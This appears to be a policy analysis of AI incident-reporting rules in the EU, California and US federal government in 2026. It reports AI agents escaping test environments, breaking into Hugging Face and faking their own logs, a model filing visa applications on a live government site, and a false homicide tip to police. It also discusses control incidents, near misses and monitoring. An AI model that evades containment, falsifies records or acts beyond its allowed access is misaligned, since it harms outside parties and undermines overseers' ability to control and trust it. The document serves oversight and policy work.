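Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, reduce the risks, protect the models against cyberattack and report serious incidents. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the reporting clause, which requires developers to inform the AI Office, part of the European Commission, "without undue delay" and to include possible corrective measures. Developers must also report to national authorities where appropriate. The Commission has published a reporting template and said that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

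DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, sets out the definition of a serious incident. It is an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of these results:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

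This definition is also based on harm, but it covers much smaller losses than California's. A model that stole $900 million would probably cause "serious harm to property", even though the loss falls short of California's billion-dollar threshold. The wording is loose, though, and DLA Piper reports broad industry criticism of the Act's vague or undefined terms.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, makes the duty more concrete. It is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show compliance with the Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Signatories send the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each new model with systemic risk. They have two days to make a first report on a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The five-day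 category includes the theft of model weights, so a signatory would have to report the foreign spy case in the earlier table even if nobody got hurt. Fischer and Presta note that the Commission's guidance also counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents but isn't binding.

The AI Office can also demand information under Article 91 of the Act, and under Article 92 it can evaluate a model itself and request access to the source code, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. A company that supplies incomplete or misleading information risks a fine. These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, when the Commission was adding 38 people to the office to monitor AI companies, according to Fortune (2026). The Commission also reserved the right to interview company staff and launched a tool for whistleblowers. SB 53 gives Cal OES no comparable power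 to demand a fuller account.

### How Europe responded to the break-ins

OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face attack. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, thinks the Act required a report in this case but might not in future ones. Fischer and Presta think even this case is unclear, because the attack caused no death, injury or serious damage that obviously fits the definition. Their doubt seems justified on the Act's wording alone, but the argument for a duty to report is stronger for a company that has signed the Code, which names cyberattacks.

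The AI Office could act before settling that question. In August 2026 the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). In October it became public that the office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about their summer break-ins. The office had decided that the documents the companies provided voluntarily were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which draws on Euronews reporting. The requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

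The Commission had not opened a formal investigation by early December, although several news reports described those requests as one. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal proceedings against both companies could start that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The maximum fine is 3% of yearly sales, or $600 million for a company with sales of $20 billion, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

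Lawyers have questioned whether the Act applies to these incidents, because it exempts research and both companies' models escaped during testing. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could still act by treating the incidents as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research, though no court has tested that argument.

A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had submitted no formal report on a separate security incident known as "RubyGems", according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. The Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it.

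The EU has therefore obtained more information from developers than California has, though mostly by requesting it. The Commission hasn't published the replies, and outsiders can't yet tell whether they have led to safer testing.

### Should a report wait for harm?

Whether an escaped agent hurts anyone depends partly on luck. The containment failure that let OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face could also have let them into a hospital network, if they had expected to find the answers there. A definition based on harm would treat the two events very differently, even though the developer would need to fix the same flaw in both cases.

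Such a definition also gives officials very little data. If models broke out 20 times a year and one breakout in 100 caused reportable harm, officials would receive one report every five years on average. If breakouts doubled to 40 a year, officials would receive one every two and a half years, and could take a decade to notice the change. If they received a report on every breakout, they would notice it within a year. Nuclear regulators missed warnings of this kind before the accident at Three Mile Island.

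There is still a reasonable case for a high threshold. A spokesperson for Cal OES told Mission Local that the law isn't meant to cover every security breach at an AI developer. If a developer's agents carried out a million tasks a day and worked around a minor restriction in one task out of 10,000, that company alone would have to file 36,500 reports a year under a rule that covered every case. Officials could easily miss the important ones, and the engineers who wrote the reports would have less time to fix the causes.

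That argument is much weaker for attacks on outsiders. If OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had filed a separate report for each outside organisation in the break-ins described by Mission Local and by Fischer and Presta, California would have received about ten reports. A state report takes only a few lines, and Arnold and Llerena think laws with such light requirements can cover more kinds of event without becoming too burdensome.

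The present threshold can also be hard to apply. Death and bodily injury are fairly clear conditions, but the deception category requires a company to judge a model's behaviour and its effect on the risk of catastrophe. A cautious company might report an event that its competitor would keep to itself. *Trust but Verify* lists how to sort incident information among the first questions California must answer, and says that the state needs to ensure it receives enough information on serious incidents. The study's advice may reach Cal OES quickly, since one member of its writing group now works there.

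### What an industrial planner could use

The state reports would be little help to an official who wanted the AI industry to grow. SB 53 doesn't require companies to report how many chips they own, how much power they need, who supplies them or what they plan to train. A transparency report gives a model's release date, languages, intended uses and types of output, which would help the official track the market but not plan power lines. The framework's section on protecting model weights might be useful, but incident reports would cover a foreign government's theft of those weights only if the theft had led to death or injury. That is probably the most serious omission for an official worried about foreign competition.

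The EU collects more of the information that industrial officials could use. The Act requires developers to keep technical documentation for the AI Office, including the computing power used for training and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. Developers must also notify the Commission when a model meets the compute threshold for systemic risk. Officials could use these figures to follow the growth of large models, but they wouldn't learn who owned the data centres or whether a company needed financial help.

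California put an industrial project in the same Act but kept it separate from safety reporting. A 14-member consortium would plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant to support research and widen access to computing power. The consortium's report, due by 1 January 2027 if the legislature provides the money, would survey the state's existing cloud infrastructure and estimate the cost of building more. The consortium belongs to the Government Operations Agency, and the Act gives it no right to see the safety reports. This arrangement avoids the conflicts of a dual mandate, but it means collecting some information about computing twice.

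The laws protect innovation mainly by limiting what companies must do. California's legislature wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", so it applied the framework, internal-use summary and penalty provisions only to large developers. Companies can redact trade secrets from published documents, but they must describe and justify each redaction and keep the original for five years. The Act also blocks new local rules on catastrophic risk from frontier developers, so that companies don't have to follow different rules in each city. In the EU, the research exemption serves a similar purpose, and models released before August 2025 have a transition period (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026).

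Some of these concessions barely hinder safety officials. A redacted trade secret, for instance, may be irrelevant to risk. Other concessions weakened oversight more. In 2024, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter California bill, after technology executives and members of Congress dismissed its concerns as speculative. The bill would have required annual outside audits and a means of shutting models down. Its author, state senator Scott Wiener, believes it would also have covered the Hugging Face break-in. In Europe, the research exemption applies to the stage of development at which the break-ins happened.

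SB 53 also doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity. If a military contract required a company to keep a model's failures secret, the company could argue that it no longer had to report them to California.

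## What does the US executive branch now ask developers to report?

The White House has taken a less formal approach than the states and the EU. On 9 October 2026, it told AI companies to report incidents involving their models immediately. It hasn't revived the Commerce Department's 2024 plan for regular reports on training runs, computing clusters and tests. Officials call the new duty mandatory, but no regulation behind it is publicly known. A month later, they were reportedly offering leniency instead to encourage companies to report.

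### Voluntary reviews before release

After President Trump revoked the 2023 order, the federal government had no standing requirement for AI developers to report to it. For the next year and a half, officials mostly planned for incidents and relied on companies to volunteer access to their models. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called on the government to include AI in its existing incident response plans. The stated aim was to minimise the impact on critical services if AI systems failed (quoted in Raunak and Cihon, *AI Incident Management*, 2026). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI, held a workshop on the subject in May 2026. More than 400 people took part (NIST, *Workshop on SI Incident Management*, 2026).

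The compulsory review system that the administration considered that month became voluntary. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, an article on a software company's news page, describes a June 2026 executive order under which CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) test models before release. In late July the government was close to finishing a framework for these reviews. However, Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, noted that it was still unclear how a review would work, what counted as a frontier model and whether companies could really refuse.

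A review before release gives officials more evidence of what a model can do than most reports provide. But it comes too late to catch problems that arise while the developer is still testing the model, which is when most of the known break-ins of 2026 happened.

### Promises at the White House

On 29 September 2026, President Trump met the leaders of large AI companies and signed a voluntary accord with them. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) counts six signers. The companies at the meeting were Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, according to *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026). They promised internal controls, internal and external audits, and oversight by their boards. Trump has called the accord "morally binding", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*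 (Stan, 2026), but no court will enforce it. The White House was considering whether to give it legal force.

Trump also used the occasion to back more data centres and rename AI "Super Intelligence", according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). CAISI soon adopted the term and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but its job is still to test models.

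Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That seems fair, since the known promises concern how companies supervise themselves, and none commits them to telling the government when something goes wrong.

The signers reportedly have until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, though no official text containing that date has been found. The audits could be useful because auditors working inside a company can look at logs that no official sees. But auditors normally report to the company that hires them, and the public may see as little of the evidence as it did in METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic.

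It is also unclear who would do the work. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) describes critics who think Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a few little-known organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, and who ask why the companies don't use established cybersecurity firms. This criticism is reasonable for containment, since keeping a program off the internet is ordinary security work, but it is weaker for deception, because a firm that investigates human hackers may have no experience determining whether a model was hiding its actions from its monitors.

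### A task force with 120 days

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor.

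The task force adopted its charter at its first formal meeting on 15 October. That gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology, weighing its opportunities and risks. It commissioned a report from the President's science advisers on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". According to the White House, the task force didn't discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting.

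The task force had taken its first action six days earlier, in response to what an AI model had done on a government website.

### Twenty visa applications and a false tip

Anthropic told the State Department on 8 October that its model had filed visa applications on the department's live website. The model filed one in May and 19 in August, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). The department said nobody had compromised its systems.

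The next day Anthropic published a report on several incidents of this kind, without naming the websites involved. In another of these incidents, a Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a false homicide tip in July. Hoefer recounts that Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised the roughly two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip.

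Most of that delay came before Anthropic knew anything was wrong. If the model sent the tip in mid-July, Anthropic found it on 25 September, and the company told the police on 5 October, then detection took about ten weeks and notification took ten days. (The exact dates are invented, but they fit Hoefer's account.) The police would have heard ten days sooner under a rule requiring companies to report within an hour of discovery, but the rule would not have sped up detection. For that, Anthropic would have had to monitor its models more closely or keep them off live websites. It chose the latter and suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations.

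Neither incident did much damage, and the State Department case might have stayed a minor embarrassment if Anthropic had not reported it. The White House responded to the report with a new demand on the whole industry. Other companies could wrongly conclude that they should keep such incidents to themselves.

### How mandatory is the directive?

In a statement to the news outlet Axios on 9 October, the task force said companies had to disclose incidents involving their models and fix what had gone wrong. According to Aydogan, the task force called this a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, described the demand as a rare attempt by the Trump administration to exert more power over AI companies. The following week, the task force's leaders said they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action,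 and a failure to take responsibility".

A White House task force can't create a legal duty for private companies just by announcing one. It needs a statute and, normally, an agency rule or order under that statute. The statement is not known to have cited a statute. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act would be an obvious candidate, and a generous court might accept a letter to developers as a demand under it. But there is no sign that the task force took the steps the section requires before an inquiry starts.

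The statement also included no penalty or means of enforcement. Suppose a developer without federal contracts discovers that one of its agents broke into a small retailer's computers, and doesn't tell the federal government. The retailer might sue or a state regulator might take action, but no known federal penalty would apply to the developer's failure to report to the task force. A false report would be riskier than none, because knowingly lying to federal officials about a material fact is a crime even when the report is voluntary. Lawyers could therefore advise developers to keep their reports short and vague.

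The task force still has ways to make companies cooperate. Michael's department buys AI models, and Ferguson's agency, the FTC, can sue companies over unfair or deceptive practices. Emergent reports that the FTC had already signalled possible legal action against AI companies over the safety of their products. This pressure works best on companies that sell to the government and is much weaker on a small laboratory with a dangerous model and no customers.

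The directive applies to all AI companies, with no threshold for computing power, revenue or spending, so it avoids the gap that the compute threshold leaves in the state laws. But it also covers thousands of small firms that build on other companies' models, and the published accounts don't explain which incidents to report. For instance, they don't explain whether to report every successful jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to ignore its safeguards. If each one counted, and users succeeded in one of every million conversations, the developer of a chatbot that handled 100 million conversations a day would have 100 incidents to report daily.

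The directive is best understood as a strong request. Large developers will probably comply with it, at least for incidents that someone else might reveal, but a company that refused would have good arguments in court.

### What counts as a control incident

A week after the directive, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which comes closer to a definition. It sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents on long tasks with little human supervision. The practices cover preparing for an incident, detecting it, responding, recovering and reporting.

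The agencies define a "control incident" as an event in which one or more AI agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures their operator has imposed to limit the task or keep people in charge. These limits can be explicit or implicit. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary told the agent to take it. A control incident can happen during development, testing or use, even if it affects nobody outside the company.

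A control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but presented a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of becoming one.

The agencies' definition includes implicit limits, those that any sensible person would have understood from the task. This matters in the visa case because Anthropic may never have told its model to stay off the State Department's website, since nobody expected it to go there. If the definition covered only explicit rules, the company could have argued that the model broke none.

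The agencies also distinguish control incidents, which an AI system causes, from cybersecurity incidents, which target an information system. A control incident need not involve hacking. For example, an agent can cause one by moving money without permission or operating machinery in an unauthorised way. The table applies the definition to some examples and compares it with California's.

| Event | Under the federal guidance | Reportable in California? |
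|---|---|---|
| A model told to use a practice form files 20 applications on the real website | Control incident, if the action counts as significant | No |
| An agent tries to leave its test environment, and a firewall stops it | Probably a near miss | No, unless it also deceived its developer in a way that raised catastrophic risk |
| A model fakes its activity logs during ordinary work | Probably a control incident | Perhaps |
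| A foreign intelligence service copies a model's weights, and nobody gets hurt | Neither, since no agent acted; it is a cybersecurity incident | No |
| A user tricks a model into helping with a burglary | Neither, since an adversary gave the instruction | No |

State officials judged that the Hugging Face break-in fell below California's reporting threshold, but it would clearly count as a control incident under the federal definition. The federal definition is better for safety oversight because it doesn't require harm to have occurred.

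The agencies don't define "significant", and they leave severity scores for future work. In the meantime each company is supposed to set its own criteria, so two developers could classify the same event differently. The exclusion of adversaries can also be hard to apply at first. If an agent reads a web page and then starts downloading private files, its developer may need days to find out whether the page contained hidden instructions. A company that waits for the answer before deciding whether it has a control incident will report late, a problem that California's deception category also creates.

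A few days later, one of the agencies, the NSA (2026), described the term differently in its press release, referring to "significant actions with real-world impacts that are outside of the user's intent". On that wording, an agent that disables its monitors inside a sealed test environment might not count, because nothing happened in the outside world. The guidance states explicitly that such events can count, and companies should follow it rather than the press release. But a developer that wants to avoid reporting such an event could cite the press release as a reason.

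### Preventing an incident and keeping the evidence

Much of the guidance concerns prevention. Developers should give agents access only to what their task requires and, where possible, limit their network access to a list of approved addresses. If Anthropic's test environment had used such a list, the model could not have reached the State Department when the practice form failed to load. Developers should also restrict communication between agents and pay particular attention to any route by which an agent could copy model weights or run a model unobserved. The agencies advise companies to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in the companies' security.

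According to Hoefer's summary, a developer should respond to an incident by preserving the evidence, reconstructing what the agents did, finding the root cause and writing an after-action report. It should then strengthen its controls before letting the agents resume work. For the visa applications, a good record would include the instructions the model received, the error it encountered, every page it visited afterwards and the network setting that allowed those visits. Another developer could use those facts to check its own systems for the same weakness.

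The agencies want logs that are hard to tamper with. In ordinary security work, such logs protect evidence from intruders and dishonest employees. An AI agent under investigation may also have a reason to change the record, and the agents in the Hugging Face case faked parts of their own records.

Developers are also advised not to rely solely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. That would be a big change. Johnson reports that Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that frontier companies had come to rely almost entirely on AI for this monitoring because of the volume of data. Someone who could read 5,000 log entries a day would need 2,000 days to get through 10 million. People can still check samples and investigate alarms, and firewalls don't require anyone to read logs. The experts Johnson cites favour combining human oversight, technical controls and AI monitors,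 which seems sensible.

Poor monitoring may also explain why so few incidents are known. Many researchers at frontier companies told Johnson's outlet or others that hundreds or thousands of similar escapes may have occurred over the summer. One thousand escapes in three months would be about 11 a day across the industry. If so, detection practices probably matter more than reporting practices.

### Where a report goes

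The last three practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. The guidance includes channels for reporting control incidents and near misses to NIST, the NSA and CISA. The guidance is voluntary, although the task force had described disclosure as mandatory a week earlier. A company could conclude that it must report but doesn't have to follow the guidance on how to do so.

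Michael is designing a separate channel for the task force. It is supposed to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems, so it would cover outside attacks that the guidance's definition leaves out. In mid-November he was still working with companies on standard procedures, according to Emergent. So for at least a month, companies were supposed to report immediately through a process that officials had not finished.

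If an agent broke into a hospital, the developer could therefore end up sending reports to Michael's office and three agencies, and perhaps two more reports if it also operated in California and Europe. It is unclear whether the federal offices will share one form. CISA's expanded form for cyber incidents, which Mascellino described in November, collects details based on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking techniques. That form would suit the hospital case well but would be a poor fit for the visa applications, in which the model filled in a public form as any visitor could.

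In its November report on the May workshop, NIST identified incident information sharing and the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as areas for future work. It also plans to update its general guidelines on responding to cyber incidents. So far the government has defined control incidents more clearly than it has specified who should be told about them.

Michael's role also gives developers a reason to be careful about what they report. He designs the reporting channel and also represents a large customer, the Pentagon, for which he negotiated in its contract dispute with Anthropic. Hoefer adds that a candid report could also help a plaintiff or prosecutor.

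### From warnings to leniency

The task force seems to have recognised the problem. At a closed meeting in November, it urged federal agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that voluntarily report critical security incidents, according to Emergent. The limits would last 12 months and could continue after. Officials reportedly told the agencies that their existing standards for taking action might be outdated and discourage companies from sharing information.

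This account needs some caution because Emergent attributes it to an unnamed administration official, and no official text has come to light. The article dates the meeting to 14 November, a Saturday, but also calls it a Thursday meeting, so it probably took place on the 12th. Still, a memo reported in December fits the same pattern. Geller (2026), in *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*, reported that the government was worried it didn't know enough about mounting threats. Geller's article concerns cybersecurity in general, and it is unclear whether the memo grew out of the November meeting.

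Even if every agency agreed, the protection would cover only action by federal regulators. The White House can't waive a victim's right to sue or stop a state from enforcing its laws. California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack within days of the meeting.

The waiver's effect on a company's decision can be estimated with Kaplow and Shavell's rule that a company reports an incident if reporting costs less than the expected cost of silence. Suppose reporting would cost a company $15 million, including $4 million in expected federal penalties, and being found out would cost it $100 million. Without leniency, the company reports if the chance of discovery is above 15%. Waiving the penalties lowers the cost of reporting to $11 million and the threshold to 11%, so the waiver changes the company's decision only when the chance is between 11% and 15%. The company would still not report an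 incident that stayed inside its own network and had a 5% chance of discovery.

The time limit adds another uncertainty. A company that reports in the eleventh month needs to know whether an agency could use the report against it in the thirteenth. Unless the agencies put the answer in writing, a cautious company will assume that they could.

The two messages are also in tension. In October the task force treated failure to report as intolerable, and in November it reportedly offered a reward for reporting voluntarily. The two could work together if the government punished concealment and was lenient towards companies that came forward. But leniency gives companies little reason to report when there is no clear penalty to escape, and the task force hadn't announced one.

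### Safety questions, defence readers

The executive branch now asks developers mostly for safety information. It asks when models get out of control, how that happened and whether the company has fixed the problem. An official planning power lines or chip subsidies would learn almost nothing from the answers. No current federal demand replaces the count of developers and computing clusters that BIS proposed in 2024.

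However, most of the officials who receive the information work in intelligence and defence. The exceptions are at NIST and at CISA, which protects civilian infrastructure. The NSA called the guidance particularly crucial for people who protect national security systems and the defence industrial base. Those officials will take seriously a model that attacks networks, and they know more about such attacks than almost anyone. They may be less interested in a false tip to a city police department, and they might prefer to study a new hacking technique quietly, whereas a safety regulator would warn its other likely victims.

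In 2024 BIS argued that the government needed safety information because the armed forces and their suppliers would depend on AI models. The task force also cites national security, but it was responding to models that had already acted on real systems, including the government's own. BIS named the statute it was relying on, explained its purposes at length and invited comments, none of which the task force is known to have done.

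The task force's industrial interests show more in its other work than in what it asks developers to report. It has to consider the opportunities of AI, and Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, also run a working group on the accord. The President announced that accord alongside his support for more data centres. If a signer reported a serious loss of control, the same officials would have to decide how to respond and what the incident meant for an agreement they wanted to succeed. They would have no known obligation to publish the report, and the guidance lets the company decide whether to tell the public.

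## How could reporting rules be designed to serve both purposes?

The American officials who receive AI incident reports also buy models and want the President's accord with the industry to succeed. Lawmakers could avoid some of the resulting conflicts by deciding in advance who reads each report and what that reader may do with it. Researchers and members of Congress published several designs for safety reporting in 2026. A government that also wants information for industrial policy has to work out how to fit it into these designs.

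### Seven choices

Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim lay out the options in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. They looked at nine American industries with established reporting systems: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Their framework describes any such system in terms of seven choices.

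| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning from failures, or holding someone accountable for harm |
| Who files and who receives | Users, victims, companies, employees, outsiders and governments |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights |
| How far the danger has progressed | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm event |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory |
| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous |
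| What the recipient does next | Shares the information, publishes it, audits the company or takes regulatory action |

The Hugging Face break-in illustrates the stages of danger. The unknown flaw in OpenAI's package service was a hazard. The hazard became a situation when OpenAI connected the service to models whose hacking filters it had turned off. If a firewall had stopped the models from getting out, the event would have been a near miss. Instead, the models entered Hugging Face's systems, which made it a harm event.

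Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems pursue both learning and accountability, because the two goals usually call for opposite choices. A government with both goals may therefore need two systems. Their reasoning also applies to industrial policy, though they weren't writing about it, because companies hoping for a government contract are discouraged from being candid, much as they are when they fear a fine.

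Their comparison covers only industries with robust reporting systems, so it can show what such systems usually look like but not which features make them work. It also leaves out security incidents, in which outsiders compromise an AI system. These include the theft of model weights, which industrial and safety officials both badly want to hear about.

### What GovAI would change

GovAI, a research organisation, published seven recommendations in September 2026 for fixing the state and European laws:

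1. Include near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to trace an AI agent to whoever is responsible for it.
5. Specify which data developers must keep.
6. Try out safe harbours for candid, early reports.
7. Require developers to plan how they will fix a failure, check that they do it, and share the lessons across the industry.

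Most of these respond to something that went wrong that year. The agents in the Hugging Face attack faked parts of their own logs, which is a good reason to specify what a developer must preserve. Better tracing would have helped when a German website was hijacked. The public learned about the hijacking from journalists rather than from OpenAI.

The last recommendation may be the most valuable, because a report does little for safety if nobody uses it. GovAI points out that the EU doesn't require developers to share lessons routinely or submit to an outside investigation. An industrial policy official would get little from any of the seven recommendations, except perhaps early news of a fault in a model the government was about to buy.

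### One recipient or two

In the industries that Wei and Heim studied, companies usually send compulsory reports to a regulator. Agencies without regulatory powers tend to run voluntary systems that punish nobody, and people trust them more. A regulator may also not want many reports, because a long list of failures makes it look bad at its job. Those failures reflect less badly on an agency that doesn't regulate the industry.

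The National Transportation Safety Board may be a better model for serious AI incidents than the usual example, NASA's handling of pilots' reports. The board investigates accidents, has no regulatory power and lets outside parties take part. Companies are more willing to cooperate because taking part gives them access to what investigators learn.

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, argues for a single federal hub to collect, analyse and distribute information on AI incidents. A hub can detect patterns that separate offices would miss. For example, if three developers each reported that an agent escaped through the same piece of software, the flaw would look like a one-off failure to an office that received only one of the reports.

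A single hub can still accept reports from many sources. Pesticide reporting in the United States draws on farm workers, poison control centres, doctors, laboratories, hospitals and most state governments, because no single party sees all the harm. AI has a similar problem. In the Gemini case, an outside laboratory may have been the first to know.

The main proposals in Congress all give the central role to the Commerce Department, which also promotes exports of American AI. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security with a clear safety mission. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint this official and would oversee both safety and export promotion.

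### Separate forms and limits on sharing

If industrial and safety officials use one form, a company answers each question once and officials can compare its answers. With separate forms, the company can report a failure without including it in a file that its customers read. But separate forms offer little protection if the two offices can share files freely, so the rules on sharing matter more than the number of forms.

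Of the proposals, Representative Nathaniel Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) has the most detailed rules for sharing reports. The Commerce Department could pass a report to other agencies, including intelligence and law enforcement, and the report would keep its legal protections. No federal, state or local government could use the information to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action against it, and nobody could use the report as evidence against the developer in court.

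These protections don't clearly cover government purchasing. If the Pentagon read a report and decided not to renew the developer's contract, that would be neither regulation nor enforcement. Agencies could also use the information to prevent a risk to national security, which is roughly the reason the Pentagon gave for blacklisting Anthropic. A sentence barring agencies from using reports in contract decisions would solve much of this problem.

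In another respect, the protections may be too generous. Suppose a report shows that a developer's test environments all share a weakness. Commerce could respond to the immediate danger, but the developer's lawyers could argue that basing a rule for the company on the report would be using it "to regulate". The bill should make clear that officials can use reports to write rules for the whole industry.

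### Learning from failures or punishing them

Moran's bill is lenient toward companies that report and harsh toward those that don't, which is close to what the economic model of self-reporting implies. The maximum penalty is $2 million, twice California's, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately, so a developer that reported 30 days late could owe $60 million. A developer that reported an incident would still be liable for it if someone could prove the case with evidence obtained independently of the report.

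The bill also requires developers to report more than accidents. A developer would have seven days to report after it "knows, or reasonably believes" that a covered model has tried to deceive its operators, get around safeguards, resist shutdown or obtain unauthorised access. The duty also covers credible attempts to steal weights, abilities that could seriously help with cyberattacks or weapons, and evidence that a model can greatly speed up AI research by itself.

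The clause on evading control could produce far too many reports because it sets no minimum level of severity. Commerce would have to address this in its guidelines, for example by asking for full reports on serious attempts and a monthly count of the rest.

The near-miss clause is better targeted. It applies when an incident was reasonably likely and would have posed a serious risk, and only luck or the action of someone other than the developer prevented it. It would cover an agent that failed to damage a power company's network because the network happened to be offline. It wouldn't apply if the developer's own firewall had stopped the agent, although the attempt itself might be reportable.

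The SAFE AI Act, a draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, puts more weight on accountability. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Congress could combine this liability with Moran's protection for reports, because a hacked company can often prove its case from its own records. But the company must first know about the attack, so a law that kept reports out of court should also require developers to tell their victims.

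### Confidential or public

Whether to publish a report depends mostly on what is in it. Wei and Heim note that sharing details of a security weakness can help attackers, while sharing information about safety hazards is critical to learning. One incident can involve both. For example, the public can safely know that an AI agent escaped, but the exact route should stay secret until other developers have closed it.

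Moran's bill leans heavily towards secrecy, exempting reports from federal and state disclosure laws. Commerce would have to tell ten congressional leaders within 48 hours about any report of an imminent or continuing serious danger. The bill sets a 30-day deadline for other cases, but read literally, that deadline applies only to supplemental reports. Congress might therefore never hear about a less urgent incident if the developer had nothing to add to its first report. This is probably a drafting mistake, and easy to fix.

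The July FRONTIER Act would share information more widely. Large developers would publish their safety frameworks, and state attorneys general could opt in to receive some of the reports. Wider sharing would help states enforce the rules and make it harder for one federal office to bury a warning, but it would also put copies of sensitive reports in as many as 50 more offices.

### What outside checkers add

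A developer's report can be honest and still give the wrong impression. For example, Anthropic judged that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developer did not intend. In its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training.

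An official who read only the shared conclusion could see no reason to follow up. METR's explanation implies that the conclusion will stop holding as models improve, because it depends on limits to their capability. METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and they suggested that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence indicated. A safety official would therefore need the unredacted material as well as the outside opinion.

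Two developers gave outside evaluators longer access that autumn. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's, and compared them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto the METR team's reports. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each for an agreed scope of work. The four organizations publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

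Embedded evaluators can notice things that a reporting form doesn't cover. But no law requires the two companies to keep them, and because METR works at both, the companies depend partly on the same small group of people. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions and wanted Congress to require them at every company.

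Supporters of the FRONTIER Act want government-licensed private organisations to do the checking. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), written for an earlier draft, argues that private verifiers are "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* adds that the government can't simply run the tests itself because adequate tests don't exist yet, and somebody has to develop them quickly.

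Khan disagrees, arguing that because there are only about five frontier labs, the government could test their models faster and more independently than a new private industry could. But a testing requirement is only as strong as CAISI's staff and tools. The Examiner's argument is a good reason to pay outside researchers to invent tests, but it doesn't show that developers should hire the people who apply them.

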